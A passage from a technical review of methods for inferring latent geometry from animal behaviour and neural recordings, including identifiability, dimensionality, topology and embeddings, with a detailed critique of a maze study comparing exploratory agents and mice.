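The meaning of a good score depends on which data the researcher held out. Testing on held-out trajectories, as in the maze study, shows whether the model predicts new stretches of behaviour, but not necessarily whether it predicts the behaviour of new mice. Testing that requires holding out all the data from some individuals, as Ji-An and colleagues did with human participants in one analysis. The number of independent recordings matters more than the number of frames. In CalMS21, attack occurs in only 5 of the 19 test videos, so a score for recognising attack depends on very few encounters.

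Predicting one step ahead can also be too easy a test, because an animal in a corridor usually keeps going. A harder test is to let the model generate behaviour from its own earlier outputs and compare the result with the animal's. Suitable measures include how often the animal repeats a choice after a reward and how quickly it changes its preference after the reward odds switch.

A model can also achieve high accuracy because the animal chooses some options more often than others. If a mouse turns left at the junction nine times out of ten, a model with no memory or goal can always give left a probability of 0.9 and have an average log-likelihood of −0.33, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. A model must beat this baseline to support a claim about strategy. A stronger baseline is perseveration, which uses a running average of past choices and ignores reward. Ji-An and colleagues' networks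 outperformed some classical models that already included perseveration.

Habits can also affect the latent geometry, as they do in the successor representation. A useful control is to simulate a mouse that makes each turn as often as the real one did, but has no memory or goal, and to train the same model on its paths. If the same geometry appears, the real mouse's strategy is not needed to explain it. The same applies to networks like Shilova and colleagues', which learn to predict from real mice's paths. Moving the water is a more direct test, because a mouse that seeks water should change its route once it discovers the move, while a mouse with a fixed turning habit would keep turning as before.

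### Same predictions, different latent states

Even a model that passes all of these tests may have the wrong latent geometry. A recurrent model updates its latent state h from an input x by hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, xₜ) and makes predictions g(hₜ). For any reversible transformation φ, we can define a second model whose state is φ(h). Its update rule undoes φ, applies f and then applies φ again, and its readout undoes φ before applying g. The two models give identical predictions for every possible input, so more behavioural data cannot distinguish them.

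Suppose a two-unit model of the maze has latent states (0, 0) at the junction, (1, 0) in the left arm and (0, 1) in the right arm, so both arms are a distance of 1 from the junction. Multiplying the first unit by ten and adjusting the other weights to compensate leaves the predictions unchanged, but the left arm is now 10 from the junction while the right arm is still 1 away. The architecture may rule out some transformations, and training may favour some solutions, but then the geometry depends on the network as well as the animal.

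Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem. Adding γE[φ(s′)] − φ(s) to the reward, where φ is any function of location and E is the average over possible next states, lowers every Q(s, a) by φ(s). This amount is the same for all the actions available in s, so their probabilities do not change. Two very different reward maps can therefore predict exactly the same path.

The number of modes is also partly the researcher's choice. Sheng and colleagues' held-out log-likelihood kept rising, from −0.65 with three intentions to −0.52 with six, but they chose three because these were easy to interpret and allowed comparison with earlier work. Three probabilities that sum to one always lie in a triangle, so that part of the geometry comes from the model's design. Ke and colleagues found that giving the model a longer history improved prediction but barely changed the inferred modes.

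Simulations in which the latent variables are known can show whether a method recovers them. Ke and colleagues simulated an agent that alternated between seeking water and going home. Only their model variant with both location-dependent switching and a memory of the previous location recovered the rewards accurately. Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent that gave up on its goal after repeated obstacles. Their model predicted the agent's behaviour best, yet a method with a single fixed reward recovered the goal-seeking reward with lower error (2.06 against 2.40).

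### Refitting from several random starts

The correct latent states are unknown for real animals, but a researcher can measure how much the inferred states vary between fits. The researcher trains the same architecture on the same data from, say, ten random starting points and keeps the fits with about equally good held-out scores. Each remaining network then processes the same held-out behaviour, which gives one latent state per network for every moment.

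The measure of agreement between fits should suit the planned comparison with the neurons. If that comparison uses distances, the researcher correlates the distances between latent states in one fit with those in another. If it uses regression, the researcher fits a linear map from one network's states to the other's on part of the data and tests it on the rest. For discrete modes, which each fit may number differently, the researcher matches the labels, then counts how often they agree.

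These measures can differ widely. In the stretched maze example, a linear map converts one set of states into the other perfectly, but the correlation between their distances is only 0.50. Mathis and Mathis (2025), in *Joint modelling of brain and behaviour dynamics with artificial intelligence*, call a representation linearly identifiable if refits agree up to a linear map. They explain that some contrastive methods, which learn to distinguish related pairs of samples from unrelated ones, have this property under certain assumptions when trained to the optimum. Variational autoencoders, which compress data and reconstruct it, do not have it without extra constraints. Mathis and Mathis consider linear agreement sufficient for decoding and clustering. It is sufficient for linear decoding, but stretching an axis can change distance-based clustering.

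Agreement between networks' predictions is weaker evidence that their latent states match. Ji-An and colleagues report that networks trained on different subsets of an animal's data made consistent predictions. For a one-unit network choosing between two actions, the predictions nearly determine the latent state, because the log-odds of the choice are a linear function of the unit's activity. With two or more units, many different states give the same odds, so the researcher has to compare the states directly.

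Refits may also agree because they share inputs or an architecture. Networks that receive the same inputs can have similar states before any training, so the researcher should also measure agreement between untrained networks. Refits with a single architecture share its biases. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* (2025), a study of networks trained on tasks, found that changing the units' activation function led to different circuit solutions, which behaved differently on unfamiliar inputs. Varying the architecture as well as the random start is therefore a stricter check. If the latent states still disagree, the researcher can compare every fit with the neural recordings and report the spread of scores, since a match that appears in only one fit may result from its random start.

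## Describing the geometry of one population

Researchers describe the geometry of a model and a brain separately before measuring how well they match. Some of the measurements they use produce convincing patterns from noise, and others change when researchers record more neurons.

### Principal components and the participation ratio

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. In the toy maze with a junction and two arms (firing rates 6, 2, 2; 2, 5, 2; and 10, 2, 5), the first component runs from the left arm to the right arm and accounts for 93% of the variance. The second runs from the junction to the midpoint of the arms and accounts for the other 7%. Three points always lie in a plane, so no variance is left for a third component.

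A component with little variance can still matter. The junction lies midway between the arms on the first component, so no single threshold on that component can separate it from both arms, but a threshold on the second component can.

Components can also be easier to model than individual neurons. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) reports that models of the primary visual cortex predicted these population-wide patterns more than 25% better than they predicted single neurons.

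If the component variances λ are 4, 1 and 1, the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², is 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 2. The activity extends along three axes but counts as two-dimensional by this measure because one axis holds most of the variance. In the toy maze, where the variances are in the ratio 41 to 3, the participation ratio is 1.15.

### Variables encoded and dimensions filled

The participation ratio measures how many dimensions the activity fills, which can be far more than the number of variables it encodes. Suppose a population encodes only heading, and its neurons' preferred headings are evenly spaced. If each neuron's firing rate follows a cosine of the heading, the states form a flat circle and the participation ratio is 2. If the tuning curves are instead bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 29 degrees, the ring curves into more dimensions and the ratio is about 4. With a standard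 deviation of 11 degrees, the ratio is about 12.

A participation ratio well above the intrinsic dimension is the sign of this kind of curvature, as in Recanatesi and colleagues' predictive network. Researchers can check for it by estimating the dimension within small neighbourhoods, where a curved surface is nearly flat. Noise makes this harder because it spreads points in every direction and can hide the surface at small scales. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) offers a local version of the participation ratio that resists noise, unlike TwoNN, a popular estimator based on each point's two nearest neighbours.

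In *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025) argue that low-dimensional computations can be expected to produce high-dimensional activity. In their model networks, a few variables drive all the neurons, but each neuron passes its input through a nonlinear function, which bends the activity out of any flat low-dimensional subspace. Another brain area could still recover the variables by taking weighted sums of the neurons' firing rates.

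Recordings also show more dimensions than the task suggests. Nieh, Schottdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of abstract learned knowledge in the hippocampus*, imaged the hippocampus of mice that accumulated evidence while moving through a virtual environment. Individual neurons jointly encoded position and accumulated evidence, but describing the population's activity took about four to six variables. The extra variables might be unlabelled aspects of the mouse's experience, or might reflect the limits of the estimate. Population activity can even have more dimensions than the behaviour itself. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* found that grid cells kept their two-dimensional torus in mice that could only run forwards or backwards on a wheel.

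### Detecting a ring or a torus

Persistent homology finds shapes such as rings and tori by growing balls around all the points at the same rate. For 12 points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring balls touch and enclose a hole when their radius reaches 0.26. The hole closes when the balls reach the centre, at a radius of 1. The method draws the hole's lifespan as a bar. Noise mostly produces short bars, so a long one suggests a real loop.

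A ring has two long bars, one for its connected piece and one for its loop. A torus has four: one for its connected piece, two for the loops around its central hole and around its tube, and one for the cavity inside.

The joint activity of a module of grid cells should form a torus because the cells' firing repeats across space. When a rat moves one lattice spacing in either of two independent directions, the population state traces a loop and returns to where it started.

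Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested this on six modules from three rats, using 65 to 149 cells per module. They first reduced the firing rates to six principal components, so even this two-dimensional surface needed six linear dimensions. They then applied persistent cohomology, which gives the same bars as persistent homology and also assigns coordinates along the loops. All six modules had the four expected bars while the rats foraged in an open arena. These bars lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data, made by shifting the cells' spike times.

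A torus recorded while a rat forages might only reflect the rat's changing position, so the sleep recordings are more informative. The torus was present in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. In those modules, individual cells also kept their places on it. The correlation between a cell's firing maps on the torus in the arena and in REM sleep averaged 0.80, compared with 0.01 for shuffled maps. Gardner and colleagues interpret this as support for attractor models, in which connections between the cells confine the activity to the torus. The one module with no torus in either kind of sleep had only 72 cells, which may have been too few to detect one.

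The bars alone do not prove that a shape is a torus, because a sphere with two loops attached would give the same counts. According to *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, the counts are sufficient to identify a torus if the object is also two-dimensional around every point, has no edges or singular points, and is orientable, meaning it has no twist like that of a Möbius strip.

Spike timing also matters. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) conclude from recordings and a simple model that neural oscillations play a key role in whether the torus appears, though shifting spikes by about 100 milliseconds had little effect on their measure of how torus-like the activity was.

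### Learned embeddings: CEBRA and MARBLE

PCA ignores both the order of the data and the animal's behaviour. CEBRA, which Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2022) introduced in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis*, uses one or both of them to train a network that maps neural activity to points in a low-dimensional space. For each moment x, it draws a positive example y₊, which should end up nearby, and several negative examples y₁ to yₙ for contrast. Training minimises the average of

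−ψ(x, y₊) + log Σ exp ψ(x, yᵢ),

where ψ is the similarity of two embedded points divided by a constant. The researcher decides what makes a positive pair. In CEBRA-Time it is closeness in time, and in CEBRA-Behavior it is a similar value of some label, such as the animal's position.

The method therefore assumes that the chosen variable is relevant to the activity, and the labels help shape the resulting geometry. Schneider and colleagues tested the labels' influence by shuffling them. In recordings from the rat hippocampus on a 1.6-metre track, decoding position from embeddings trained with the true position and direction gave a median error of 5.8 cm and an R² of 0.73. With shuffled labels, the median error was 44.7 cm and R² was −0.50, which is worse than always guessing the average position.

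CEBRA-Time, which had no access to position, produced an embedding similar to the position-based one, and persistent cohomology detected a ring in both. A ring is expected if the population distinguishes the outward run from the return, since the two runs together make a loop. The embeddings from shuffled labels had the topology of a hollow sphere because CEBRA had been set up to place every point on one. Distances in a CEBRA embedding thus depend on the training objective as well as the neurons, and are a poor substitute for distances in the original activity. If a researcher trained CEBRA with position labels on both an agent and a mouse, the two embeddings could match largely because of the shared labels.

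*MARBLE* (Gosztolai, Peach and colleagues, 2025) is a method for comparing dynamics without behavioural labels. It joins each recorded state to its neighbours in a graph and attaches an arrow from each state towards the next one in time. The arrows around a state make up its local flow field. A network turns each flow field into a vector, and training pulls the vectors of neighbouring states together and pushes others apart. Researchers can then compare two conditions or two animals by measuring how far one's cloud of vectors would have to move to become the other's.

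MARBLE still requires trials to be grouped by condition, and it assumes that trials in the same condition follow the same dynamics. It also assumes that the manifold is smooth and that there are enough recorded states for the neighbours to be meaningful. One of its two modes is unaffected by rotations of the local flow, which makes it suitable for comparing systems that share no neurons. In simulated networks performing a memory task, this mode detected gradual changes in dynamics as the researchers varied the input strength, but a method that aligns linear subspaces did not.

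Gosztolai and colleagues then analysed the same rat recordings that Schneider and colleagues had used. They fitted a linear map from one rat's three-dimensional embedding to another's and used R² to measure how consistent the embeddings were across rats. MARBLE's embeddings were more consistent than CEBRA-Time's but less consistent than CEBRA-Behavior's. Some of CEBRA-Behavior's lead may come from the position labels it used for every rat, so MARBLE's result is better evidence that the rats' neural dynamics were alike. However, the linear map removes any differences in how the embeddings are stretched or rotated.

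Measures such as tortuosity, which is how winding a path through the space is, describe movement without training a network.

### Four quantities that predict generalisation

A population can have a clear geometry that is of little use for solving new tasks. In *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024; published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026), Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung worked out which features of the geometry make it useful. Their theory concerns stimuli that differ in several underlying variables, such as an object's size and position. Each task splits the stimuli into two classes, such as large and small, with a straight cut through the space of these variables.

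A simple readout learns each task from p labelled examples. It computes the weights w = (1/p) Σ yx, where x is the population's response to an example and y is +1 or −1 depending on its class. It then assigns a new response to a class by the sign of w·x. Averaged over all such tasks, the error rate is

E = (1/π) tan⁻¹ √[π/(2pc²PR) + 1/f + 1/s − 1].

Here PR is the participation ratio, and c measures how strongly overall activity varies with the underlying variables. The signal-signal factorisation f reaches its maximum of 1 when the population represents different variables along orthogonal directions with equal variance. The signal-noise factorisation s is high when other variability in the responses lies outside those directions. Increasing any of the four while holding the others fixed lowers the error.

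Only the term with c and PR shrinks as the number of examples grows. If c²PR = 0.1, f = 0.8 and s = 4, the readout's error is 31% after 10 examples and 22% after 100, and it never falls below 20% with more examples. Guessing would give an error of 50%.

The derivation assumes Gaussian data and large numbers of neurons, variables and examples, but the formula also accurately predicted the readout's error on real recordings from two macaques. The macaques had viewed images of 64 objects that varied in six ways, including size, position and angle. The recordings covered two visual areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which comes later in visual processing. The error was lowest in IT, higher in V4 and highest for the raw pixels. Signal-signal factorisation was highest in the pixels, so ranking the three by that quantity alone would have been wrong. IT had by far the highest signal-noise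 factorisation.

Representations with different geometries can perform equally well. In trained artificial networks, applying the nonlinearity within a layer raised the dimension and lowered the correlation c, but the error usually changed only slightly. Equally good readouts from a model and a brain region are therefore weak evidence that the two share a geometry.

The best geometry depends on how much the animal has learned. The optimal code gives little variance to the less informative variables when examples are few, then spreads the variance more evenly as the number of examples grows, which raises its dimension. According to The Transmitter's *Error equation predicts brain’s ability to generalize*, the published study found that dimension rose with performance in artificial networks and in biological data, including recordings from rats learning a navigation task. Valeria Fascianelli,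 a neuroscientist who was not involved, told the magazine the dimension might instead shrink in tasks where the animal must find a hidden rule among many visual features.

The researcher has to know the underlying variables to calculate c, f and s, and the formula treats all other variation as noise. If a mouse's hippocampal activity varies with both its position and its thirst but the researcher has recorded only its position, the thirst-related activity counts as noise and may lower s.

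### Distances in t-SNE and UMAP plots

t-SNE and UMAP draw high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions by trying to keep each point close to its original neighbours. They often produce well-separated islands, and readers tend to assume that islands far apart on the page represent very different states. Neither method preserves these larger distances. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly interpret them anyway.

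The clusters in these plots can also be misleading. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites work by Chari and Pachter, who found that both methods often misrepresented neighbourhoods and clusters in single-cell genomic data. It also cites real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE did not show even after reasonable tuning.

A plot made with a method such as UMAP may be misleading if its layout changes with the random seed or the settings. To check whether a gap between two clusters is real, a researcher can measure the distance between the same groups in the original activity. To check the clusters themselves, they can count how many of each point's nearest neighbours in the plot were also its neighbours in the original space. Gardner and colleagues used UMAP only to display the torus and ran their topological test on the six principal components.

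### Smooth noise that looks like structure

PCA can make slowly changing noise look simple and orderly. A random walk, for example, moves by an independent random step each time. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for a long walk in very many dimensions, component k holds a fraction 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component therefore holds 61% and the second 15%, and the participation ratio is 2.5, even though the walk has no preferred direction.

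Component k of the walk also follows a cosine with k half-cycles over the length of the data. Plotting the second component against the first gives a smooth U. Neural activity that drifts during a session could produce the same curve, and a researcher could easily mistake the bottom of the U for the moment the brain changed state.

Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss a related finding by Shinn that PCA yields oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth or are time-shifted copies of one another. They also point out that jPCA, a method for identifying rotations in neural activity, can find rotations that do not exist.

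Wave-like components may be an artefact if their periods match the length of the trial or session instead of anything the animal did. *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017) suggests fitting PCA to the first half of the data and applying it to the second half. If the data are a random walk, the first component loses most of its dominance in the second half. This check is fair only if the animal behaves similarly in both halves, because a mouse that explores different maze arms in each half could fail it even if its neural map is real. Researchers can also run the whole analysis on artificial data that are as smooth as the recording but contain no rotation.

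Independent evidence can also help show whether a pattern found by PCA is meaningful. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applied PCA to networks during training and treated a trend in the resulting curves as meaningful only because the networks' errors on unfamiliar data showed a matching trend.

### Too few neurons or trials

*Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015) found that estimates of the participation ratio from a limited number of trials tend to be too low. For example, if 100 neurons vary independently and equally, the true participation ratio is 100, but an estimate from 100 trials would be about 50.

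The number of neurons affects the participation ratio even with unlimited trials. If N neurons have equal variance and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the ratio is N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ²]. With ρ = 0.1, it is 39 for 64 neurons and 86 for 600. A network of 64 units and a recording of 600 neurons could therefore appear to differ in dimension purely because of their size.

An estimate of dimensionality that keeps rising as the researcher adds neurons or trials suggests bias from limited sampling. Plotting the estimate against sample size reveals this pattern, and *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* provides a participation ratio corrected for the bias. Before comparing the network with the recording, the researcher can also draw repeated samples of 64 neurons and use the same conditions for both systems.

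Modelling a population's dynamics may require much more data than describing its geometry. Dinc and colleagues estimate that a few thousand neurons may be enough to decode what a population represents at one moment, but that predicting its path over several seconds may require millions. In their simplified model, the error in the estimated dynamics is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recorded neurons, so halving the error takes four times as many neurons.

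*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) proposes a test of whether different parts of a population give the same pattern of distances. The researcher randomly divides the neurons or units into two halves, computes a dissimilarity matrix from each, correlates the two matrices, and averages the result over many divisions. If the halves disagree, a new sample of neurons from the same region might also give a different pattern. The researcher has to divide the neurons or units themselves, not their principal components. When Raju rotated one representation onto its principal components, the score fell from 0.90 to nearly zero, even though the rotation leaves every distance in the full space unchanged.

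A good representation can score low. DINOv2, a vision model that performs well on new tasks, scored in the bottom quarter of 170 models on five of six datasets. Dividing the trials instead of the neurons tests whether the distances are repeatable within a session. Raju (2026) examines this repeatability in *Geometric Stability of Neural Population Codes*.

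## The same predictive model trained on agents and on mice in a maze

Shilova and colleagues asked whether the way a learner samples a maze changes the geometry of its latent states. They trained the same predictive model separately on paths that simulated agents chose and on recorded paths of mice. The maze, architecture and loss stayed the same, so a consistent difference in latent geometry between two groups of learners should come from their paths.

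### The maze and the mice

The mouse data, which Ke and colleagues also modelled, come from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The maze is a binary tree with 127 nodes, made up of 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends. From the root, a mouse passes six junctions before it reaches a dead end. One of the dead ends has the water port.

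Besides the ten thirsty mice, Rosenberg and colleagues tested ten that had water in their cage, with the port turned off. They left out one of these ten because it barely entered the maze. The median mouse made 16,192 steps between nodes.

All ten thirsty mice found the port within 2,000 seconds, and after about ten rewards they had learned to reach it efficiently. Late in the night, about 75% of their runs from the entrance to the port had no wrong turns. Even so, they spent 84% of their time in the maze exploring, which Rosenberg and colleagues define as any time when a mouse is not on a direct path to the port or the exit. The mice that were not thirsty spent 95% of their time exploring.

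Shilova and colleagues used the data from the thirsty mice and reduced each record to the sequence of nodes the mouse visited. They kept each mouse's bouts (its trips into the maze and back out) in their original order. Some other models of these data start from more heavily processed paths. For example, *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) uses 200 trajectories from the thirsty mice that a clustering algorithm had aligned across animals to reduce variability, so they would be poorly suited to a study of how individual mice differ.

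### The model

The model carries a memory hₜ of 64 numbers from one step to the next. Suppose it is at node xₜ and about to take action aₜ, which is left, right or back. A prior network uses the memory, the node and the action to produce a latent state zₜ of 16 numbers, which represents the coming move. It gives a mean and a variance for each number, so its output is a probability distribution:

p(zₜ | hₜ, aₜ, xₜ).

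After the move, a posterior network produces its own distribution for the same latent state, this time using the node that the learner reached:

q(zₜ | hₜ, aₜ, xₜ₊₁).

The latent state then updates the memory. The model uses both to compute a probability for each possible next node and a probability of finding water there. Shilova and colleagues use the mean of the prior for the geometric analysis, because it represents the move before its outcome is known.

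Training minimises

L = L_x + βL_KL + λ_r L_r + λ_s L_sparse.

L_x is the negative log-probability of the node the learner reached, and L_r is the equivalent for water, reweighted because water is rare. L_KL measures how far the posterior is from the prior. L_sparse is the sum of the absolute values of the posterior mean's entries, which pushes unneeded entries towards zero. The weight β rises to 0.001 early in training, λ_r is 1, and λ_s is 0.1.

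During training, L_x and L_r depend on the posterior latent state, which has the next node as an input, so the posterior only has to pass that node on. The model learns to predict through L_KL, which trains the prior, which does not have the next node as an input, to match the posterior.

The model also has an easier task than Recanatesi and colleagues' arena network, which had to work out its location from sensor readings. This model receives the current node as input, and the same action at the same node always leads to the same place. The maze has 126 links between nodes, each passable in both directions, so the model has to learn a table of 252 moves.

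### Agents that explore and agents that seek water

Each agent trains its model on moves that it chooses with the help of that same model. It has an exploratory mode and a reward-driven mode. When exploring, it tends to choose moves with a high expected information gain,

EIG = H[p(zₜ | hₜ, a, xₜ)] − E H[q(zₜ | hₜ, a, xₜ₊₁)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and E is an average over the next nodes that the model considers likely. The score is high if seeing the outcome of action a should greatly reduce the uncertainty about the latent state.

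In the reward-driven mode, the agent follows a value map. To build the map, it averages the model's predictions of water at each node over the last 50 bouts, then spreads these values to neighbouring nodes along moves it made in those bouts. At each step it goes to the neighbour with the highest value.

At every exploratory step, the agent switches to the reward-driven mode with probability p. It stays in that mode until it reaches the port, and then has to explore for seven steps before it can switch again. With p = 0 it never seeks water. With p = 0.025 the switch comes after 40 eligible steps on average, and with p = 0.05 after 20. The share of time an agent spends seeking water also depends on its value map, because an agent with a bad map can take a long time to reach the port. Shilova and colleagues trained 30 agents with different random seeds for each value of p.

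Agents with low p learned the moves of the maze faster and more accurately, but they were not always the quickest to find water, since an agent with p = 0 has no tendency to return to the port. Time to reward was shortest when p was about 0.025 to 0.05. It rose at higher values because the agents relied on value maps that they had not explored enough to correct. Strongly reward-driven agents often failed to learn which node had the water.

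### Three measures of the latent geometry

Shilova and colleagues show the latent states in UMAP plots, which can distort distances, but they calculated their three measures in the original 16 dimensions. Two of the measures apply to segments, which are stretches of a path that lead only away from the root or only towards it.

Spatial alignment measures whether the latent states in a segment are in order of depth, meaning distance from the root. The researchers project the states onto their first principal component and compute

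ρ_depth = |Spearman(PC₁(z), depth)|,

where Spearman is the correlation between two sets of ranks. Suppose that four states at depths 1, 2, 3 and 4 fall at 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9 on the component. Their ranks are 1, 3, 2 and 4, and the correlation is 0.8.

Shilova and colleagues do not give a chance level for this measure, but it is easy to calculate. Two points always have an absolute correlation of 1. Three points have six possible orders, two with an absolute correlation of 1 and four with 0.5, so the average for a random order is 0.67. The average is 0.50 for four points and 0.37 for six, the number of moves from the root to an end node.

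Transition consistency measures whether inward and outward moves occupy different regions of the latent space. For each latent state i, it is the share of the k nearest states that have the same direction:

Cᵢ = (1/k) Σ 1{dir(j) = dir(i)},

where the sum runs over the k neighbours j, and 1{…} is 1 if the directions match and 0 otherwise. If four of an inward move's five nearest neighbours are also inward moves, it scores 0.8. Chance is about 0.5, because a mouse that returns to the root has made as many inward moves as outward ones.

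Tortuosity measures how much a segment winds through the latent space. It is the length of the path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends:

τ = Σ‖zₗ₊₁ − zₗ‖ / ‖z_L − z₁‖.

For the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the path length is 2 and the ends are 1.41 apart, so τ = 2/1.41 = 1.41. τ is 1 for a straight path and for any path with only two points. If all the states in a segment were equally far from one another, τ would be 2 for three states and 5 for six.

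Short segments therefore tend to have higher alignment and lower tortuosity even if the latent states have no order. A fair comparison between agents needs segments of equal length, but the paper does not report segment lengths for different values of p. It is unclear which agents would benefit. A successful run from the root to the port is a long segment, but an agent with a wrong value map could shuttle back and forth between two nodes.

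Spatial alignment also cannot distinguish a latent state that tracks depth from one that tracks the number of steps since the last reversal, because depth changes by exactly one at each step within a segment. Even a latent state that drifts randomly can score well, because the first principal component of a long random walk rises or falls throughout. A stricter version would project all segments onto one shared axis and check whether states at the same depth in different branches fall close together.

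### Results for agents and mice

Exploratory agents did better on all three measures, even though the loss does not directly reward an organised geometry. Their latent states followed depth more closely, inward and outward moves were better separated, and their paths were smoother. In the UMAP plots, their states formed branches, while those of more reward-driven agents were more compact and less organised.

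For the mice, Shilova and colleagues trained a separate model on each animal's bouts. They gave the agents bouts of approximately the same length as the mice's and a similar total amount of experience. To describe how broadly each mouse sampled the maze, they calculated its normalised visitation entropy,

E = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 127,

where pᵢ is the share of its visits that went to node i. A mouse that visited all 127 nodes equally often would score 1. One that divided its visits equally among the seven nodes on the direct path from the root to the port would score 0.40.

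The models trained on mice with higher visitation entropy scored better on all three measures. Mouse B5, which explored widely, produced a branched geometry like that of the exploratory agents. Mouse C8, which repeatedly took the route to the port, produced a more compact geometry without clear branches.

The visitation entropies of the mice fell within the range of agents with p between 0 and about 0.025, so the mice resemble exploratory or slightly reward-driven agents. None of them sampled the maze as narrowly as the agents with high p. The paper's data therefore support a milder comparison than the one in the abstract, which compares mice like C8 with "reward-driven, exploitative agents".

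These two groups also differ in why they sampled narrowly. All ten mice had found the port, and many of their repeated trips were efficient runs to a place they knew. Many agents with high p never reliably identified the port. If these agents' latent states are disorganised, it may be because they were stuck following a wrong value map, which did not happen to C8.

### Separating the learned map from the places sampled

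Shilova and colleagues call their mouse result an association because they did not manipulate the mice's behaviour. They also call it only a prediction about neural activity. The further objections and controls discussed here are not theirs.

The researchers collected the latent states while each learner followed its own path, so even identical networks could get different scores. Suppose that two agents have the same network, in which the path to the port has a tortuosity of 1.41 and every other path has a tortuosity of 1 (the numbers are invented). If 80% of the first agent's segments and 10% of the second's are on the path to the port, their averages are 1.33 and 1.04. The second agent would appear to have learned a smoother map, although the two maps are the same.

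Transition consistency may have the opposite bias. When an agent repeats a move many times, the move's nearest neighbours are likely to include near-copies of it, which always share its direction. This would raise the scores of reward-driven agents, yet they scored lower, so the real difference may be larger than reported. Shilova and colleagues balanced their measure of prediction error across the different moves in the maze, but they do not describe a similar correction for the geometry.

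Testing every network on the same moves would solve this problem. After training, the researcher would fix each network's weights, start it with the same blank memory, and lead it from the root to each of the 64 end nodes and back. These trips cover all 252 moves. Every segment has six moves, so this also removes differences in segment length.

Fixing the weights matters because the models keep learning throughout the bouts. In the plot for B5, the latent states form sub-branches by when the bouts took place, which Shilova and colleagues link to learning. If an analysis mixes states from early and late in training, the same move can appear in two places only because the network has changed.

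Some of the test moves will be unfamiliar to a learner that rarely left the route to the port, so the researcher should report scores separately for moves that all the learners made often. If reward-driven agents have orderly latent states on those moves and disorderly ones elsewhere, they have learned a good map of a small area. C8 provides some evidence for this, since its model had lower prediction error along its well-used route. If the agents' states are disorderly even on familiar moves, that would be much stronger support for the claim that exploration organises the whole map.

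### What an untrained network would score

Transition consistency may also be high before the network learns anything, because the action is an input to the prior network. "Back" is the only action that leads inward, so the input already contains the direction of every move.

Suppose the first layer of an untrained network adds a random vector for the node to a random vector for the action. If the layer is wide, any two node vectors are about the same distance d apart, and so are any two action vectors. Two states with the same action at different nodes are then about d apart, while two states that differ in both node and action are about 1.41d apart. The nearest neighbours of a "back" state would mostly be other "back" states, so transition consistency would be close to 1.

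The real network is more complicated than this because it has memory and later layers, but a simple check is to give several networks random weights, run them through the same test moves as the trained networks, and calculate all three measures.

All the agents receive the action in the same way, so this input cannot by itself explain why exploratory agents scored higher. How to interpret the difference depends on how untrained networks score. If they scored 0.5, the network would have learned to separate the two directions through exploration. If they scored 0.95, the directions would have been separate from the start, and the lower scores of the reward-driven agents would mean that training on narrow experience had made the directions less separate.

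The same caution applies to single units. Shilova and colleagues found units in both the memory and the latent state that were active in particular subtrees, end nodes or paths, but they do not treat these units as direct counterparts of neurons. The model receives its current node as an input, so an untrained network could show some of this tuning too.

### Broad coverage and exploration

Visitation entropy measures how evenly a learner spreads its visits, not how well it explores. The most efficient tour that covers the maze and returns to the root takes every link once in each direction. It scores 0.97 rather than 1 because it passes each junction three times and each end node only once. A walker that chooses at random among the available moves also scores 0.97 in the long run.

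Rosenberg and colleagues used a measure that does distinguish these cases. They counted how many end-node visits a mouse needed to reach 32 different end nodes, and divided 32 by that count. The best possible score is 1, and a random walker scores 0.23. The mice averaged 0.39, whether or not they were thirsty.

Most of the mice's advantage over a random walker comes from simple turning habits. The mice usually went forward at a junction instead of reversing, tended to alternate left and right turns, and slightly preferred turning off a straight corridor to continuing along it. Rosenberg and colleagues simulated walkers with the same turning probabilities as each mouse. These walkers reached about 87% of the mice's efficiency, although they had no map and remembered only their last move.

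Training the predictive model on these walkers' paths would provide the habits-only control that the mouse result needs. Shilova and colleagues could run a similar test on their agents by replacing the moves chosen for information gain with random ones, which would show whether seeking information contributes anything beyond coverage.

### Differences between individual mice

The correlation in mice was measured in at most ten animals, which behaved very similarly. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the probabilities describing turning habits had a standard deviation of less than 0.03 across mice, and that the balance between exploring, drinking and leaving also varied little. With so few animals and such a narrow range of behaviour, one or two unusual mice could strongly affect the correlation.

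The amount of data may be a confounder. All the mice that Rosenberg and colleagues analysed took an average of 15,257 steps, with a standard deviation of 3,340. A mouse that took more steps gave its model more training, which could improve the geometry regardless of how evenly the mouse spread its visits. Cutting every record to the same number of steps would remove this difference. Shilova and colleagues could also refit each mouse's model from several random starts, to match the 30 seeds they used for the agents.

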